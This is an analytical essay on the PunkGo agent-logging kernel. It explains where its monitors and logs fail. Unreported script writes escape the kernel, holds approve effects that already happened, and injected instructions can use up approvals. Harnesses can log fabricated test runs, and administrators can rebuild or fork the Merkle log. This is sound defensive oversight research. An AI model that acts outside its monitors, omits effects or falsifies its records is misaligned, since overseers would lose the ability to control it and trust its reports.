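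They prove that a rule is enforceable exactly when it meets this condition and two simpler ones, provided that a program can recognize which finite runs are possible. The first simpler condition is that a program can always work out, in finite time, whether a given beginning can belong to a run that obeys the rule. The second is that the empty run, in which nothing has happened, obeys the rule.

### The build script as a sequence of events

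With this condition, the two designs can be compared on the running example. Six kinds of event are enough:

- *start* and *end*: `build_docs.sh` starts and finishes.
- *write-docs*: the script changes a page under `workspace/docs`.
- *write-config*: the script changes `workspace/config/deploy.yaml`.
- *submit(x)*: the harness sends the kernel a report about x.
- *commit(x)*: the kernel enters that report in its log.

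The file rule forbids every write outside `workspace/docs`. The log rule forbids the kernel from committing a report that the actor's permissions don't cover.

| Arrangement | Events that take place | File rule | Log rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference monitor on file access, halts the script | start, write-docs | Obeyed | Obeyed, since nothing enters a log |
| Reference monitor on file access, blocks one write | start, write-docs, end | Obeyed | Obeyed, since nothing enters a log |
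| Committer, harness reports the script | start, write-docs, write-config, end, submit(script), commit(script) | Broken at the third event | Obeyed |
| Committer, harness also reports the second write | start, write-docs, write-config, end, submit(script), commit(script), submit(config) | Broken at the third event | Obeyed |
| Faulty committer that accepts the second report | the same seven events, then commit(config) | Broken at the third event | Broken at the eighth event |

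The file rule meets all the conditions for enforcement by a monitor on file access. Every run that breaks the rule contains a first forbidden write, which the monitor can refuse because *write-config* is controllable. Comparing a file's path with a pattern takes finite time, and an agent that has done nothing has broken no rule.

The committer can at best observe the start of the script and the two writes. The short run *start, write-docs, write-config* breaks the file rule, but each of its non-empty beginnings ends in an event that the committer can't stop. The empty beginning doesn't satisfy the condition either, because it can still continue into a run that obeys the rule. The condition therefore fails, and the committer can't enforce the file rule. Refusing to commit the report about the script changes the sixth event but not the third.

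The qualification "at best" matters because Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor sees every event. PunkGo's kernel sees only submissions, and the harness decides what to submit. In the third row of the table, *write-config* never reaches the kernel. Ligatti and colleagues list this among the ways a monitor can fail. For example, a monitor may be unable to enforce rules about a hardware device if an application can reach the device directly and the monitor can't intercept the access.

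The log rule is easier for a committer to enforce because the kernel itself performs each commit. Before committing a report, it can check the report against the actor's permissions and refuse to commit it. Only a fault in the kernel or access to its stored data would produce the last row.

### PunkGo's boundary invariant

Zhang states five invariants, which are conditions that should hold throughout the kernel's operation. The one on boundaries covers every action $A$ by an actor $p$ with the list of writable targets $W(p)$:

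$$(\text{target}(A), \text{type}(A)) \notin W(p) \Rightarrow A \text{ is not committed and produces no log entry}$$

This is the log rule. But Zhang states the corresponding security goal as "Agents cannot act beyond declared writable_targets", which sounds much more like the file rule. The invariant establishes the goal only if "act" means "get a submission accepted". PunkGo's formal definitions allow that reading because they define an action as the five-part message from the previous section. A person who wants to protect `deploy.yaml` would probably understand "act" differently.

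Zhang's argument for the invariant rests on the order of the kernel's seven steps. A rejected action never gets past validation, which Zhang says ensures that "no state changes occur". The argument is sound for the state in PunkGo's formal model, which consists of the log, the actors' permissions and the active envelopes, with energy balances tracked alongside. The model contains no files, so a proof in it can't show that a file stayed the same.

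Zhang's seven-case test of the `workspace/docs` restriction has the same scope. It covered attempts to change various targets, a forbidden type of action, the exemption for `observe` and root's power to override the restriction.

In each case the outcome was the kernel's decision to accept or reject a submission. The kernel never compares a submission with the disk, so it would have made the same decisions whether or not any file had changed. A test of the file rule would have to run a script that writes to `deploy.yaml` and then check whether the file had changed. With PunkGo and no other confinement, the file would change.

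The preprint claims "full defense" against untrusted agents, but only those that operate "within the kernel's jurisdiction", which limits the claim considerably. A separate problem is that rejected submissions leave no log entry, so the record is incomplete.

### What a hold delays

PunkGo's holds, which make certain submissions wait for a person's decision, look more like control over effects than the boundary check does. In Zhang's formal definition, when a human approves a held request, the next step is to "execute the original action", then settle the cost and append the result. Read on its own, this suggests that the kernel waits for approval and then runs the program.

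The rest of the preprint rules that out. The kernel starts no external processes, and Zhang makes no exception for approved actions. On approval, the kernel only resubmits the original report to itself, and an `execute` report can pass its checks only if the program has already finished, so "execute" in the definition can only mean "process the submission".

Suppose a hold rule covers every `execute` on a target under `external/`, and the agent runs `external/publish.sh`, which uploads the documentation to a public website. The script finishes at 9:00, and the harness reports the run to the kernel a second later. The kernel finds the matching rule, writes a hold request to the log and waits. At 11:00 a person notices that the documentation contains a customer's name and rejects the request, but the pages have already been public for two hours.

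After the rejection, the kernel keeps the usual 20% of the energy it had locked. The log contains the request and the rejection, which helps in finding out what happened, but no ordinary entry for the program run. The hold postponed and then cancelled that entry, but it did not stop the upload. Under *Kairos*, the upload would have waited at the proxy or failed.

Zhang compares PunkGo's holds with the approval mechanisms of three other tools, among them the `interrupt()` function of LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The comparison covers how each mechanism works, whether a request has a cost, and whether the mechanism leaves a protected record. PunkGo does well on the last two. The comparison omits the timing of the pause, which matters more for prevention. A harness that pauses before it calls a tool can prevent the effect, even if it keeps no record.

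The kernel can hold a file change before it takes effect if the harness submits the planned change and waits for an answer. The submission contains a fingerprint of the new content, so the approval applies to one exact version. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows why this matters with two examples in which Alice's agent reads an email and drafts a reply, which she approves. If her approval permits the next message regardless of content, an instruction hidden in the email can make the agent use up the approval by sending her private data, and the monitor then refuses her own reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the monitor denies a message with any other content.

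In the second example, the monitor compares the outgoing message with the approved one. PunkGo has no such check between approval and the write to disk, so the harness can get approval for one version of a file and write another unless the file store requires a permit for the exact change.

### What a committer does control

The kernel does have full control over some things, because they exist only inside it and it makes every change to them. Energy balances are the clearest case. Zhang's rule is that no actor's balance ever becomes negative:

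$$\forall p, t:\ E(p,t) \geq 0$$

The rule that no deduction may exceed the remaining budget is a safety property, because a run breaks it at the first deduction that does. The kernel performs the subtraction, so it can refuse that deduction in advance. In Zhang's test, the kernel stopped the seventh `mutate` from exceeding the remaining budget, but the agent could still have made a seventh change to a file without reporting it.

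Permissions work the same way, because the kernel creates every envelope and registers every agent. An agent may be able to start a second model as an ordinary process, but it can't give that model a registered identity or its own budget. For all of these objects, and for the log, the kernel decides on each change before it happens, as a reference monitor requires, as long as the agent can't reach the kernel's stored data by another route.

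Reports of past effects can also inform later decisions, as failures do in the login example. If an agent reportedly writes outside the boundary, a committer-style kernel could refuse to create new envelopes for that agent until a person has investigated. PunkGo already lets a human revoke an envelope. The kernel then rejects the agent's later submissions, except `observe`, but any process the agent has started keeps running.

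PunkGo can help prevent effects if the harness cooperates. Basin and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the system queries the monitor before each controllable action and follows its "permit" or "deny" response. A harness could use PunkGo this way for its own file edits. Suppose an injected instruction leads the model to request a change to `deploy.yaml` through the harness's editing tool. The harness submits the planned change as a `mutate`, the kernel rejects it, and the harness returns an error to the model without touching the file.

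PunkGo's threat model treats the model and the harness as one untrusted actor, but in practice the harness deserves more trust. The model is unpredictable and reads text from strangers, while the harness is ordinary code that people can inspect and that usually does what its developers intended. Asking first therefore offers real protection against a misled model, provided the model can't alter or bypass the harness.

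A tool that runs commands lets the model bypass the kernel, as `build_docs.sh` does in the running example. Even a harness that fully complies with the kernel can request approval only for the effects it predicts.

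## Does the record match what the agent did?

A harness can request permission only for the effects it predicts and report only the effects it detects, so PunkGo's log can differ from what the agent did.

The log may omit some of the agent's effects. In the running example, the harness reports that it ran `build_docs.sh` but not that the script changed `deploy.yaml`. The log may also list actions that never happened. For example, a bug might make the harness skip the tests it should run after each build but still log a test run with exit code 0.

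A record is complete if it has no missing entries and accurate if it has no false ones. Each property is of little use without the other. An empty log, for example, is accurate because it contains no false entries, but it omits everything the agent did.

### What PunkGo's completeness invariant covers

Zhang promises a "complete, verifiable record of every AI agent action" on a person's own hardware. The invariant behind this promise covers an action $A$ if its target and type are on the actor's list of writable targets $W$ and if it passes the reserve step, where the kernel locks energy for it. For every such action, the log $\mathcal{L}$ contains an entry $e$:

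$$\big((\text{target}(A), \text{type}(A)) \in W(\text{actor}(A)) \ \wedge\ A \text{ passes reserve}\big) \Rightarrow \exists e \in \mathcal{L} \text{ recording } A\text{'s commit or hold status}$$

PunkGo's formal model defines an action as a message to the kernel, so the invariant guarantees that every accepted submission has a log entry. The promise of a record of every action sounds as if it also covers every effect the agent caused, but the proof does not support that.

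The proof relies on the kernel's fixed order of steps, which is supposed to ensure that every submission with enough energy produces either an ordinary entry or a hold request. But the proof leaves out the payload check, which comes between reserve and append. An `execute` report without an exit code can meet both conditions of the invariant, fail the payload check and leave no entry. Zhang could repair the invariant by adding the condition that the payload is valid.

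Several kinds of effect can occur without an entry:

- The actor never submits the action.
- The kernel rejects the submission because the target is outside the actor's boundary, as it would with a report of the write to `deploy.yaml`.
- The envelope has too little energy left.
- The payload has the wrong form.
- The harness or the whole machine crashes after the effect and before the append.

Zhang tries to keep the energy budget from damaging the record. An axiom requires the kernel to produce enough energy in each interval for at least one action of the type that uses the most. But the kernel divides this energy among the agents, and the energy an `execute` uses has no upper limit because it grows with the program's output. Envelopes can also run out, and the log then omits any further changes the agent makes. Zhang accepts this, putting protecting the budget ahead of recording actions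 that exceed it.

To test the completeness invariant, Zhang sent the kernel 20 submissions: five each of `observe`, `create` and `mutate`, plus five `mutate` actions on targets under `system/`, which only root may change. The kernel recorded the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without recording them. In a separate test of holds, it recorded both the request and the response.

These results are consistent with the invariant. They can't show whether the log covers all of an agent's effects, because Zhang compared the number of log entries with the number of submissions, and the test contained no unreported action. The test also contained no `execute`, so it couldn't reveal the gap that a missing exit code causes.

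### Rejected reports

Zhang deliberately leaves rejected submissions out of the log, relying on the energy each attempt uses to discourage probing. However, the kernel rejects an out-of-bounds submission before it deducts any energy.

A stronger objection comes from the order of events in PunkGo. When a reference monitor refuses a request, the effect doesn't happen, so the only thing missing without a log entry is some evidence of the attempt. When PunkGo's kernel rejects a report, the effect has usually happened already. The log therefore omits the changes the agent had no permission to make, which are the ones its owner would most want to know about. If the kernel rejects the report of the write to `deploy.yaml`, the log is the same as if the harness had never reported it.

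Unlogged refusals also cause problems in harnesses that people already use. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' records with a separate ledger kept outside the harness. One of the harnesses, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for one call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent refused replies without recording them, because they contained more than one call or an invalid argument. The refused calls had no effects, but the record would mislead a reader about what the model had tried to do.

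Zhang suggests that PunkGo could optionally log rejections as `observe` events that use no energy. But an agent could then flood the log with forbidden requests, and PunkGo's commits get slower as the log grows. The kernel could instead deduct a little energy for each rejection, or combine repeated rejections into one entry with a count. Combining them would also work for an agent that has no energy left.

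### When the system crashes between the effect and the entry

Suppose the harness writes a new version of `workspace/docs/index.md`, and the power fails before the kernel logs the report. After the restart, the file is different but the log has no record of the change. PunkGo's companion program stores events while the kernel is down, but that doesn't help if the harness stops before passing the event on.

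A partial remedy is to make two entries. Before acting, the harness logs an intent entry, which names the target, the planned change and an identifier for this attempt. After acting, it logs an outcome entry with the same identifier. A crash can then fall in four places:

| When the crash happens | Entries after the restart | Did the effect happen? | What the log alone can show |
|---|---|---|---|
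| Before the intent entry | None | No | No effect, provided the harness always logs its intent first |
| Between the intent entry and the effect | Intent | No | Outcome unknown |
| Between the effect and the outcome entry | Intent | Yes | Outcome unknown |
| After the outcome entry | Intent and outcome | Yes | The reported outcome |

The two middle cases leave identical logs, with only the intent entry. A crash halfway through the effect, when the script has rewritten 20 of 40 pages, leaves the same log. The remedy is partial because a reader can learn from the log that something needs investigating and where to look, but not what happened.

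The harness has to check the sink to find out whether the action happened. If the intent entry contains a fingerprint of the new page, the harness can compare it with the file on disk. For a payment, it can query the payment service for a transaction with that identifier. Retrying is harmless for a file write with fixed content, but it could send a payment twice.

A committer-style kernel controls only the log, so keeping the record accurate is harder than in a database, which also controls its data and can finish or undo a half-done change.

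Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, build the rule of logging first into a formal model of agent actions. For every effect $m$ within a declared boundary, they assume that the trace contains an event $e$ with

$$\text{Observe}(e, m) \wedge \text{Seal}(e) < \text{Commit}(m)$$

The condition is that $e$ captures the effect and that the recorder sealed $e$ before the effect's commit point, when the effect becomes durable. This is an assumption about how people deploy the system, and cryptography can't guarantee it. Rhodes and Kang derive it from the restriction that only the executor may hold the credentials needed to make changes. If the build script has its own write access to `deploy.yaml`, the assumption fails.

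If a system carries out an action before logging it, a crash between the two steps may leave the action unrecorded. If it logs the action first, a crash may leave an entry for an action that never happened. This second error is easier to deal with because somebody can find the unfinished entry and look into it.

The software must also distinguish an unknown outcome from a failure. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a program for running agents that repairs its history after an interruption. It adds a stub result, marked as interrupted, to every tool call that has no result, so that the model can continue. The stub doesn't reconstruct or undo the call's effect. In one of Yu's ten fault tests, a write followed by a failure left changed data behind. A model that takes "interrupted" to mean "not done" could repeat an action that had succeeded.

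*ADF-EA* (2026) is stricter. Its rules stop an agent from declaring a task complete while the outcome of a relevant action is unresolved, and the agent can't clear the uncertainty by renaming its plan.

PunkGo has no separate type for an intent. A planned `mutate` can serve as one, but the kernel accepts an `execute` only after the program has ended, so the format doesn't allow an intent entry for a program run. A crash is likely to do the most damage during such a run, because a program can make many changes before it stops.

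### Entries that are false

Because PunkGo checks the form of a report and not its truth, the kernel would accept the one about the skipped tests.

The fingerprints still have some value, because the actor can't later claim to have reported different output. But the actor chooses what to fingerprint. A faulty harness could attach the fingerprint of Monday's successful test output to Tuesday's report, and the entry would be false even though every field referred to real data.

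Protecting the log against later changes doesn't ensure that its entries were accurate when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding harness aider, so that each log entry contained a fingerprint of the one before, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had altered the records after aider wrote them.

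Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made a single alteration to each of 115 records and asked language models whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The test was deliberately hard, using only alterations that a strong model had failed to pick out when shown the original and the altered copy side by side. Clumsier alterations would presumably be easier to notice, but a record that matters in a dispute may well contain careful ones.

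### The comparison with Certificate Transparency

Zhang compares PunkGo with Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates. The comparison is right in one respect, since both leave it to others to check whether their contents are true. But certificate logs have outside support that PunkGo lacks by default.

The issuing authority signs each certificate, and the logs accept only certificates whose signatures lead back to an authority they recognize, so an outsider can't add one in an authority's name. A PunkGo submission includes the actor's name, but Zhang's five-part format has no signature, and the preprint doesn't explain how the kernel confirms that the named actor sent the message. This matters most when several agents share a kernel and one could submit reports under another's name.

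A certificate log contains the same certificates that browsers check, so an entry can't differ from the thing it records. But a PunkGo entry is a description of an event that happened elsewhere, and the description may not match the event.

Browsers keep the certificate logs complete. Chrome and Safari, for example, reject a publicly issued certificate unless it comes with signed promises from recognized logs to include it. An authority could still issue a certificate in secret, but those browsers wouldn't accept it. In the running example, the file store accepts the write to `deploy.yaml` whether or not anyone has reported it. A sink could enforce reporting as browsers do by requiring a permit before each write.

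A website's owner can also recognize a false certificate, because they know which certificates they ordered and can search the logs for others. An agent's owner usually has no such knowledge of what the agent did, and reads the log to find out.

### Why the agent's own account can't be enough

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, for many claims, neither a better log format nor a cleverer auditor can close the gap between the record and what the agent did.

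Zhao considers claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy. In the main example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. An auditor applies a rule to the available records, and the rule returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

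The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may omit actions, but Zhao assumes that it never records an action it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't change those records. A world is one possible history of the period, including its records.

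The proofs depend on a simple lemma. Suppose two worlds contain the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that reads only the records must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one world and "contradicted" in the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". The two crashes that leave only an intent entry are such a pair.

The main result follows from the lemma. If any world could gain a forbidden action without a change in the independent records, then a sound rule never returns "supported". Adding such an action to a world where the claim is true makes the claim false. The independent records don't change, and neither does the audited party's log if the party leaves the action out. By the lemma, the rule must then return "undecidable" in both worlds.

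Signatures and hash chains can't show that a log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded leaves every signature valid. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because people can use the same account.

Refuting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If the records show one email from the agent, and a complete list of approvals contains none for it, the claim that every email was approved is false, even if other records are missing.

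PunkGo's kernel independently records which submissions arrived and what it decided. If the kernel is sound and nobody has tampered with its data, its log can support the claim that no accepted submission exceeded its budget. But the log can never support the claim that the agent changed nothing outside `workspace/docs`, because it records only the changes the agent chose to report, and an unreported write to `deploy.yaml` would leave it unchanged.

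Zhao proves a similar result about approvals. If only the audited party records that a person approved an action, no sound rule can confirm the approval. PunkGo does better than a harness that records its own approvals, because the kernel logs the answer to each hold request, but this helps only with actions the actor submits.

Zhao's assumption that nobody invents entries is optimistic, given the skipped tests and the false records from aider. Dropping it wouldn't make the agent's log more conclusive, because it would only add possible worlds. It would also make some refutations less certain, since an auditor could no longer take the agent's entry as proof that the agent acted.

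The theorems give necessary conditions. A second writer doesn't help if the agent can act by a route that the writer doesn't see.

### Where a second account can come from

Dai and colleagues tested a second writer. Their sandbox kept a ledger of the processes that ran and of what passed between the harness and the model. They compared this ledger with the harness's record, counting anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, with records in five formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations. The language models, which had only the record to check, had done much worse on alterations of the same kind.

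For an agent on a personal computer, the operating system is the most obvious second writer. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checked programs inside the operating system's kernel when chosen events occur. Its monitor marks the agent's process. The mark passes to every process that a marked process starts, every ordinary file it writes, and any process that later reads such a file.

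In the *Agent-Warden* test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another process renamed the file. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, then read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, captured the agent's part but not the link to the later reader. Each of the two versions of *Agent-Warden* reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines. The system slowed the test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5%. The researchers designed this single scenario themselves, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it would miss something.

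An auditor who relies on such a trace has to trust the Linux kernel and the privileged program that loads the monitor. Cui and colleagues also report that the monitor misses some ways of reading and writing files, including memory-mapped access, and may lose a file's mark after a restart. They add that it links a parent process to everything its child did, even if the parent never used the result.

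Matching the trace with PunkGo's log is also difficult. A trace records thousands of file operations but not their purpose, while PunkGo's log might contain one entry for the script that caused them. Zhang mentions this kind of cross-check as future work and calls the matching an independent research problem.

Many of an agent's actions take effect on other people's computers, where the service that receives the request can be the second writer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system of this kind called Sello. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service uses this key to encrypt a receipt that only the owner can read, signs the receipt with its own key, and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds the receipts by searching the log for a fingerprint of the token. Each receipt gives the type of action, fingerprints of the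 input and output, the result and the time. In Figuera's measurements, a receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create, not counting the time to send it to the log.

An agent can't forge such a receipt without the service's key. The owner still has to trust that the service doesn't collude with whoever runs the agent, and that the log returns every matching receipt. If the log returns only ten of twenty receipts, those ten still pass all the cryptographic checks. If the agent acts without calling a participating service, there is no receipt. Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello in 2026 and that services have little reason to.

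Figuera contrasts Sello with PunkGo, which he says can observe every action at the kernel level. Zhang's own account doesn't support this, because PunkGo's kernel receives only what actors submit. Receipts from outside services are therefore as useful to someone with a PunkGo log as they are to the owner of a hosted agent.

A record also becomes more credible if someone replays a recorded step with the same inputs and gets the same result. Rhodes and Kang list what replay requires, including the software versions, the random seeds and every outside input, such as the exact web page the agent received. PunkGo's log contains a fingerprint of the command and its environment, but to repeat the build, someone would also need the script and the source pages as they were at the time.

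*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of "replay". The first reloads the stored record and checks that its parts are consistent. The second runs the task again and compares the new trace with the old one. In the paper's system, the first took 1.31 milliseconds and the second took 16.88 seconds.

When Hu and colleagues attached valid evidence to the wrong claim, run or source version, the lighter check detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. Tying test output to its run in a similar way could expose a harness that reused Monday's output on Tuesday. But both kinds of replay start from what the recorder wrote, and Hu and colleagues assume that the recorder is trustworthy. Rerunning the tests shows whether they pass but can't show that the agent ran them on Tuesday.

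Several executors can also confirm the same result, as in Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain for organizations that know each other but don't fully trust each other. A client sends a proposed transaction to several endorsing computers. Each computer runs the transaction on its own copy of the data without applying the changes, then signs a list of the values the transaction read and the values it would write. If enough of these lists agree, the network places the transaction in sequence with others and applies the changes if the values it read are still current.

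Zhang rejects Fabric as an alternative to PunkGo's log because a personal computer doesn't need several machines to agree on the order of events. That is reasonable, but Fabric's endorsement feature is separate from that agreement, and a single kernel could use it. Three executors could build the documentation in separate copies of the workspace and sign fingerprints of every file that changed, and the kernel would log the result if two of them agreed. The user would have to trust that no two executors fail in the same way. The method suits repeatable work such as a build. It works poorly for a language model, whose output can vary from run to run, and it doesn't work for an action that nobody can try out first.

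Some processors, including those with Intel's SGX or TDX, can show which program wrote a report. They run the program in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies its code. Zhang proposes to run PunkGo's kernel this way to protect the log from the machine's administrator. That wouldn't make the entries more accurate, since the kernel would still receive the same reports. The executor would also have to run in a protected area before an auditor could confirm that known code had started the program and reported its result. The auditor would then have to trust the executor's code and the processor's maker. Rhodes and Kang point out that even a program with a valid signed statement can take a series of unauthorized actions.

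These methods cover different errors. The table applies them to three cases: the script's unreported write to `deploy.yaml`, the false report of a test run, and an email the agent sent without reporting it.

| Second account | Write to `deploy.yaml` | False test report | Unreported email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system trace | Found | Found, because no test process started | Missed by *Agent-Warden*, which doesn't trace network traffic |
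| Receipt from the receiving service | Missed, because a local file has no such service | Missed, for the same reason | Found, if the mail service issues receipts |
| Rerun | Found, if the script does the same again | Missed, if the tests pass when someone runs them | Missed |
| Several executors | Found, if they list every changed file | Found, because they would have to run the tests | Missed, because nobody asks them about it |
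| Executor on attested hardware | Found, if its code records file changes | Found, if its code runs the tests and writes the report | Found only if the agent can't send mail any other way |

An operating-system trace combined with receipts from outside services would cover all three cases. The trace is available now on Linux, although Zhang ran PunkGo's tests on Windows. The companies that run the outside services have not yet agreed to issue receipts.

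### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Zhang presents European law as a reason to build such records soon. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Zhang also cites Article 19, which requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the date the requirements for high-risk systems become enforceable.

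That date no longer holds, because in July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, that postponed these duties. According to Zhao, Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Zhao also notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who has to write them. The passage on automatic recording doesn't require anyone other than the agent to write the log, so a log could comply and still give an auditor only the agent's own account. An international and a European standard with more technical detail on logging were close to completion in September 2026.

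Zhang argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, and that PunkGo would let people who run agents on their own machines comply by themselves. Most of these people probably don't have to comply, because Article 12 covers only high-risk systems. An agent that updates a project's documentation is unlikely to be high-risk. If the same agent screened job applicants for a company, it could fall under Annex III, and the company would need to know by December 2027 whether its logs satisfied Article 12.

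## Can anyone tell if the record was altered?

Someone can also change a log after the kernel has written it. If a job applicant disputes what a company's agent did in March, the company might want to change an entry before anyone asks to see it. PunkGo keeps its log in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets anyone with an earlier summary of the log detect such a change. This protection can fail if the summaries are kept on the same computer as the log, because an administrator can replace them too.

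### Eight entries in a tree

The fingerprints in PunkGo's log are 32-byte cryptographic hashes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Zhang assumes that nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who changes an entry can also compute its new hash.

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the specification also known as RFC 6962, define the tree that PunkGo uses. It has one formula for a log entry $d$, which forms a leaf of the tree, and another for a node that joins two hashes $a$ and $b$:

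$$\text{leaf}(d) = \text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, d)$$

$$\text{node}(a,b) = \text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, a \,\|\, b)$$

The sign $\|$ means that one string of bytes follows another. Without the extra byte at the start, someone could forge a log entry by joining the two hashes below a node, because the leaf for that 64-byte entry would have the same hash as the node.

Suppose the log has eight entries, and entry 3 reports that `build_docs.sh` failed with exit code 1. The kernel computes the leaf hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$ and joins them in pairs. It then joins the pairs, and finally the two halves. If $h_{1:4}$ stands for the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, the tree looks like this:

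| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root hash | $h_{1:8}$ |
| Halves | $h_{1:4}$, $h_{5:8}$ |
| Pairs | $h_{1:2}$, $h_{3:4}$, $h_{5:6}$, $h_{7:8}$ |
| Leaves | $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$, $h_4$, $h_5$, $h_6$, $h_7$, $h_8$ |

The root hash summarizes the whole log in 32 bytes. An auditor who has the root hash and a copy of entry 3 can confirm that the entry is in the log without seeing the other seven. The auditor needs an inclusion proof, which consists of $h_4$, $h_{1:2}$ and $h_{5:8}$, and does the following:

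1. Compute $h_3$ from the entry.
2. Join $h_3$ and $h_4$ to get $h_{3:4}$.
3. Join $h_{1:2}$ and $h_{3:4}$ to get $h_{1:4}$.
4. Join $h_{1:4}$ and $h_{5:8}$, and compare the result with the root hash.

Three 32-byte hashes total 96 bytes. If someone has changed the exit code to 0, $h_3$ is different, and so is every hash computed from it, so the final result doesn't match the root hash.

The proof grows slowly because each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. When the number of entries $n$ is not a power of two, the left side of the tree holds as many entries as the largest power of two below $n$. With 10,000 entries, the left side holds 8,192, or $2^{13}$. The proof for an entry there needs 13 hashes to reach the top of the left side and one more for the right side, for a total of 14 hashes, or $14 \times 32 = 448$ bytes. Proofs for the 1,808 entries on the right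 need between 8 and 12 hashes. In general, a proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, so 20 are enough for a million entries.

A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, also reveals changes, but its proofs are much longer. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 800 MB with the chain and 3 KB with the tree.

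### Comparing an old log with a new one

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log with a particular root hash. An auditor needs a separate consistency proof to check that this log is a continuation of the one they saw last week.

Suppose the auditor saved the root hash when the log had six entries. At that time the left side covered four entries and the right side two, so the root hash was $\text{node}(h_{1:4}, h_{5:6})$. The log now has eight entries. The consistency proof consists of $h_{1:4}$, $h_{5:6}$ and $h_{7:8}$. The auditor computes the old root hash from $h_{1:4}$ and $h_{5:6}$, then uses all three to compute the new one:

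$$h_{1:8} = \text{node}(h_{1:4},\ \text{node}(h_{5:6}, h_{7:8}))$$

If both results match, the first six entries are the same in both logs, so the new log is the old one with entries added at the end. If someone had changed entry 3 in the meantime, the two root hashes would depend on different values of $h_{1:4}$, and no proof could match both.

### PunkGo's tests

Zhang tested the append-only invariant, under which old entries never change, by submitting five actions and then editing the third entry's payload directly in the database, bypassing the kernel. The entry's hash no longer matched the leaf hash in the tree, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root hash.

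The test shows that the tree can reveal an edit, but nothing prevented the edit. It was also an easy case, because Zhang still had the original root hash to compare with and left the tree's hashes unchanged, whereas a careful intruder would update them too.

The integrity invariant requires the root hash to match the log's current contents. To test this, Zhang submitted ten actions and checked an inclusion proof for each with a verifier that shared no code with the kernel. All ten proofs passed. They contained 3.6 hashes on average, which agrees with the formula. Eight entries need four hashes and two need two, so the average is $(8 \times 4 + 2 \times 2)/10 = 3.6$.

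Zhang then added five entries, and the verifier confirmed that the 10-entry log was a prefix of the 15-entry log. Because the verifier is separate from PunkGo, this is good evidence that PunkGo builds its tree correctly and that an auditor can check it without PunkGo's software. But Zhang ran the test on an honest log, and the integrity invariant would also hold for a forged one, because someone who rewrites every entry and rebuilds the tree gets a new root hash that matches the new contents.

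PunkGo's proofs are short, but producing them becomes slow as the log grows:

| Entries | Hashes in the proof | Size | Median time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 128 bytes | 0.03 ms |
| 100 | 7 | 224 bytes | 0.16 ms |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 1.4 ms |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 19.3 ms |

The delay occurs because PunkGo loads every hash, which also slows down recording. With 10,000 entries, it reads roughly 20,000 hashes to return 14. This takes 19 milliseconds, which doesn't matter to someone checking a single entry.

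The tree structure doesn't require this. Crosby and Wallach point out that the hash over a full part of the tree never changes. In the example, $h_{1:4}$ is final once the log has four entries. A program can store these hashes and look up only the few that a proof needs.

### What an administrator can do

Someone with administrator rights can bypass the kernel by stopping it and editing its database directly. If the kernel and the agent run under the same user account, a script that the agent starts may be able to do this without administrator rights.

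Such a person can attack the log in several ways:

- They can rebuild the tree. To hide the failed build in entry 3, they change the exit code to 0 and recompute $h_3$, $h_{3:4}$, $h_{1:4}$ and the root hash. Every entry, including the false one, then has a valid inclusion proof.
- They can cut off the end. If they delete entries 7 and 8, the first six still form a valid tree, with the same root hash the log had when it contained six entries.
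- They can keep two logs and show a different one to each reader. Either log passes every check when a reader looks at it alone.

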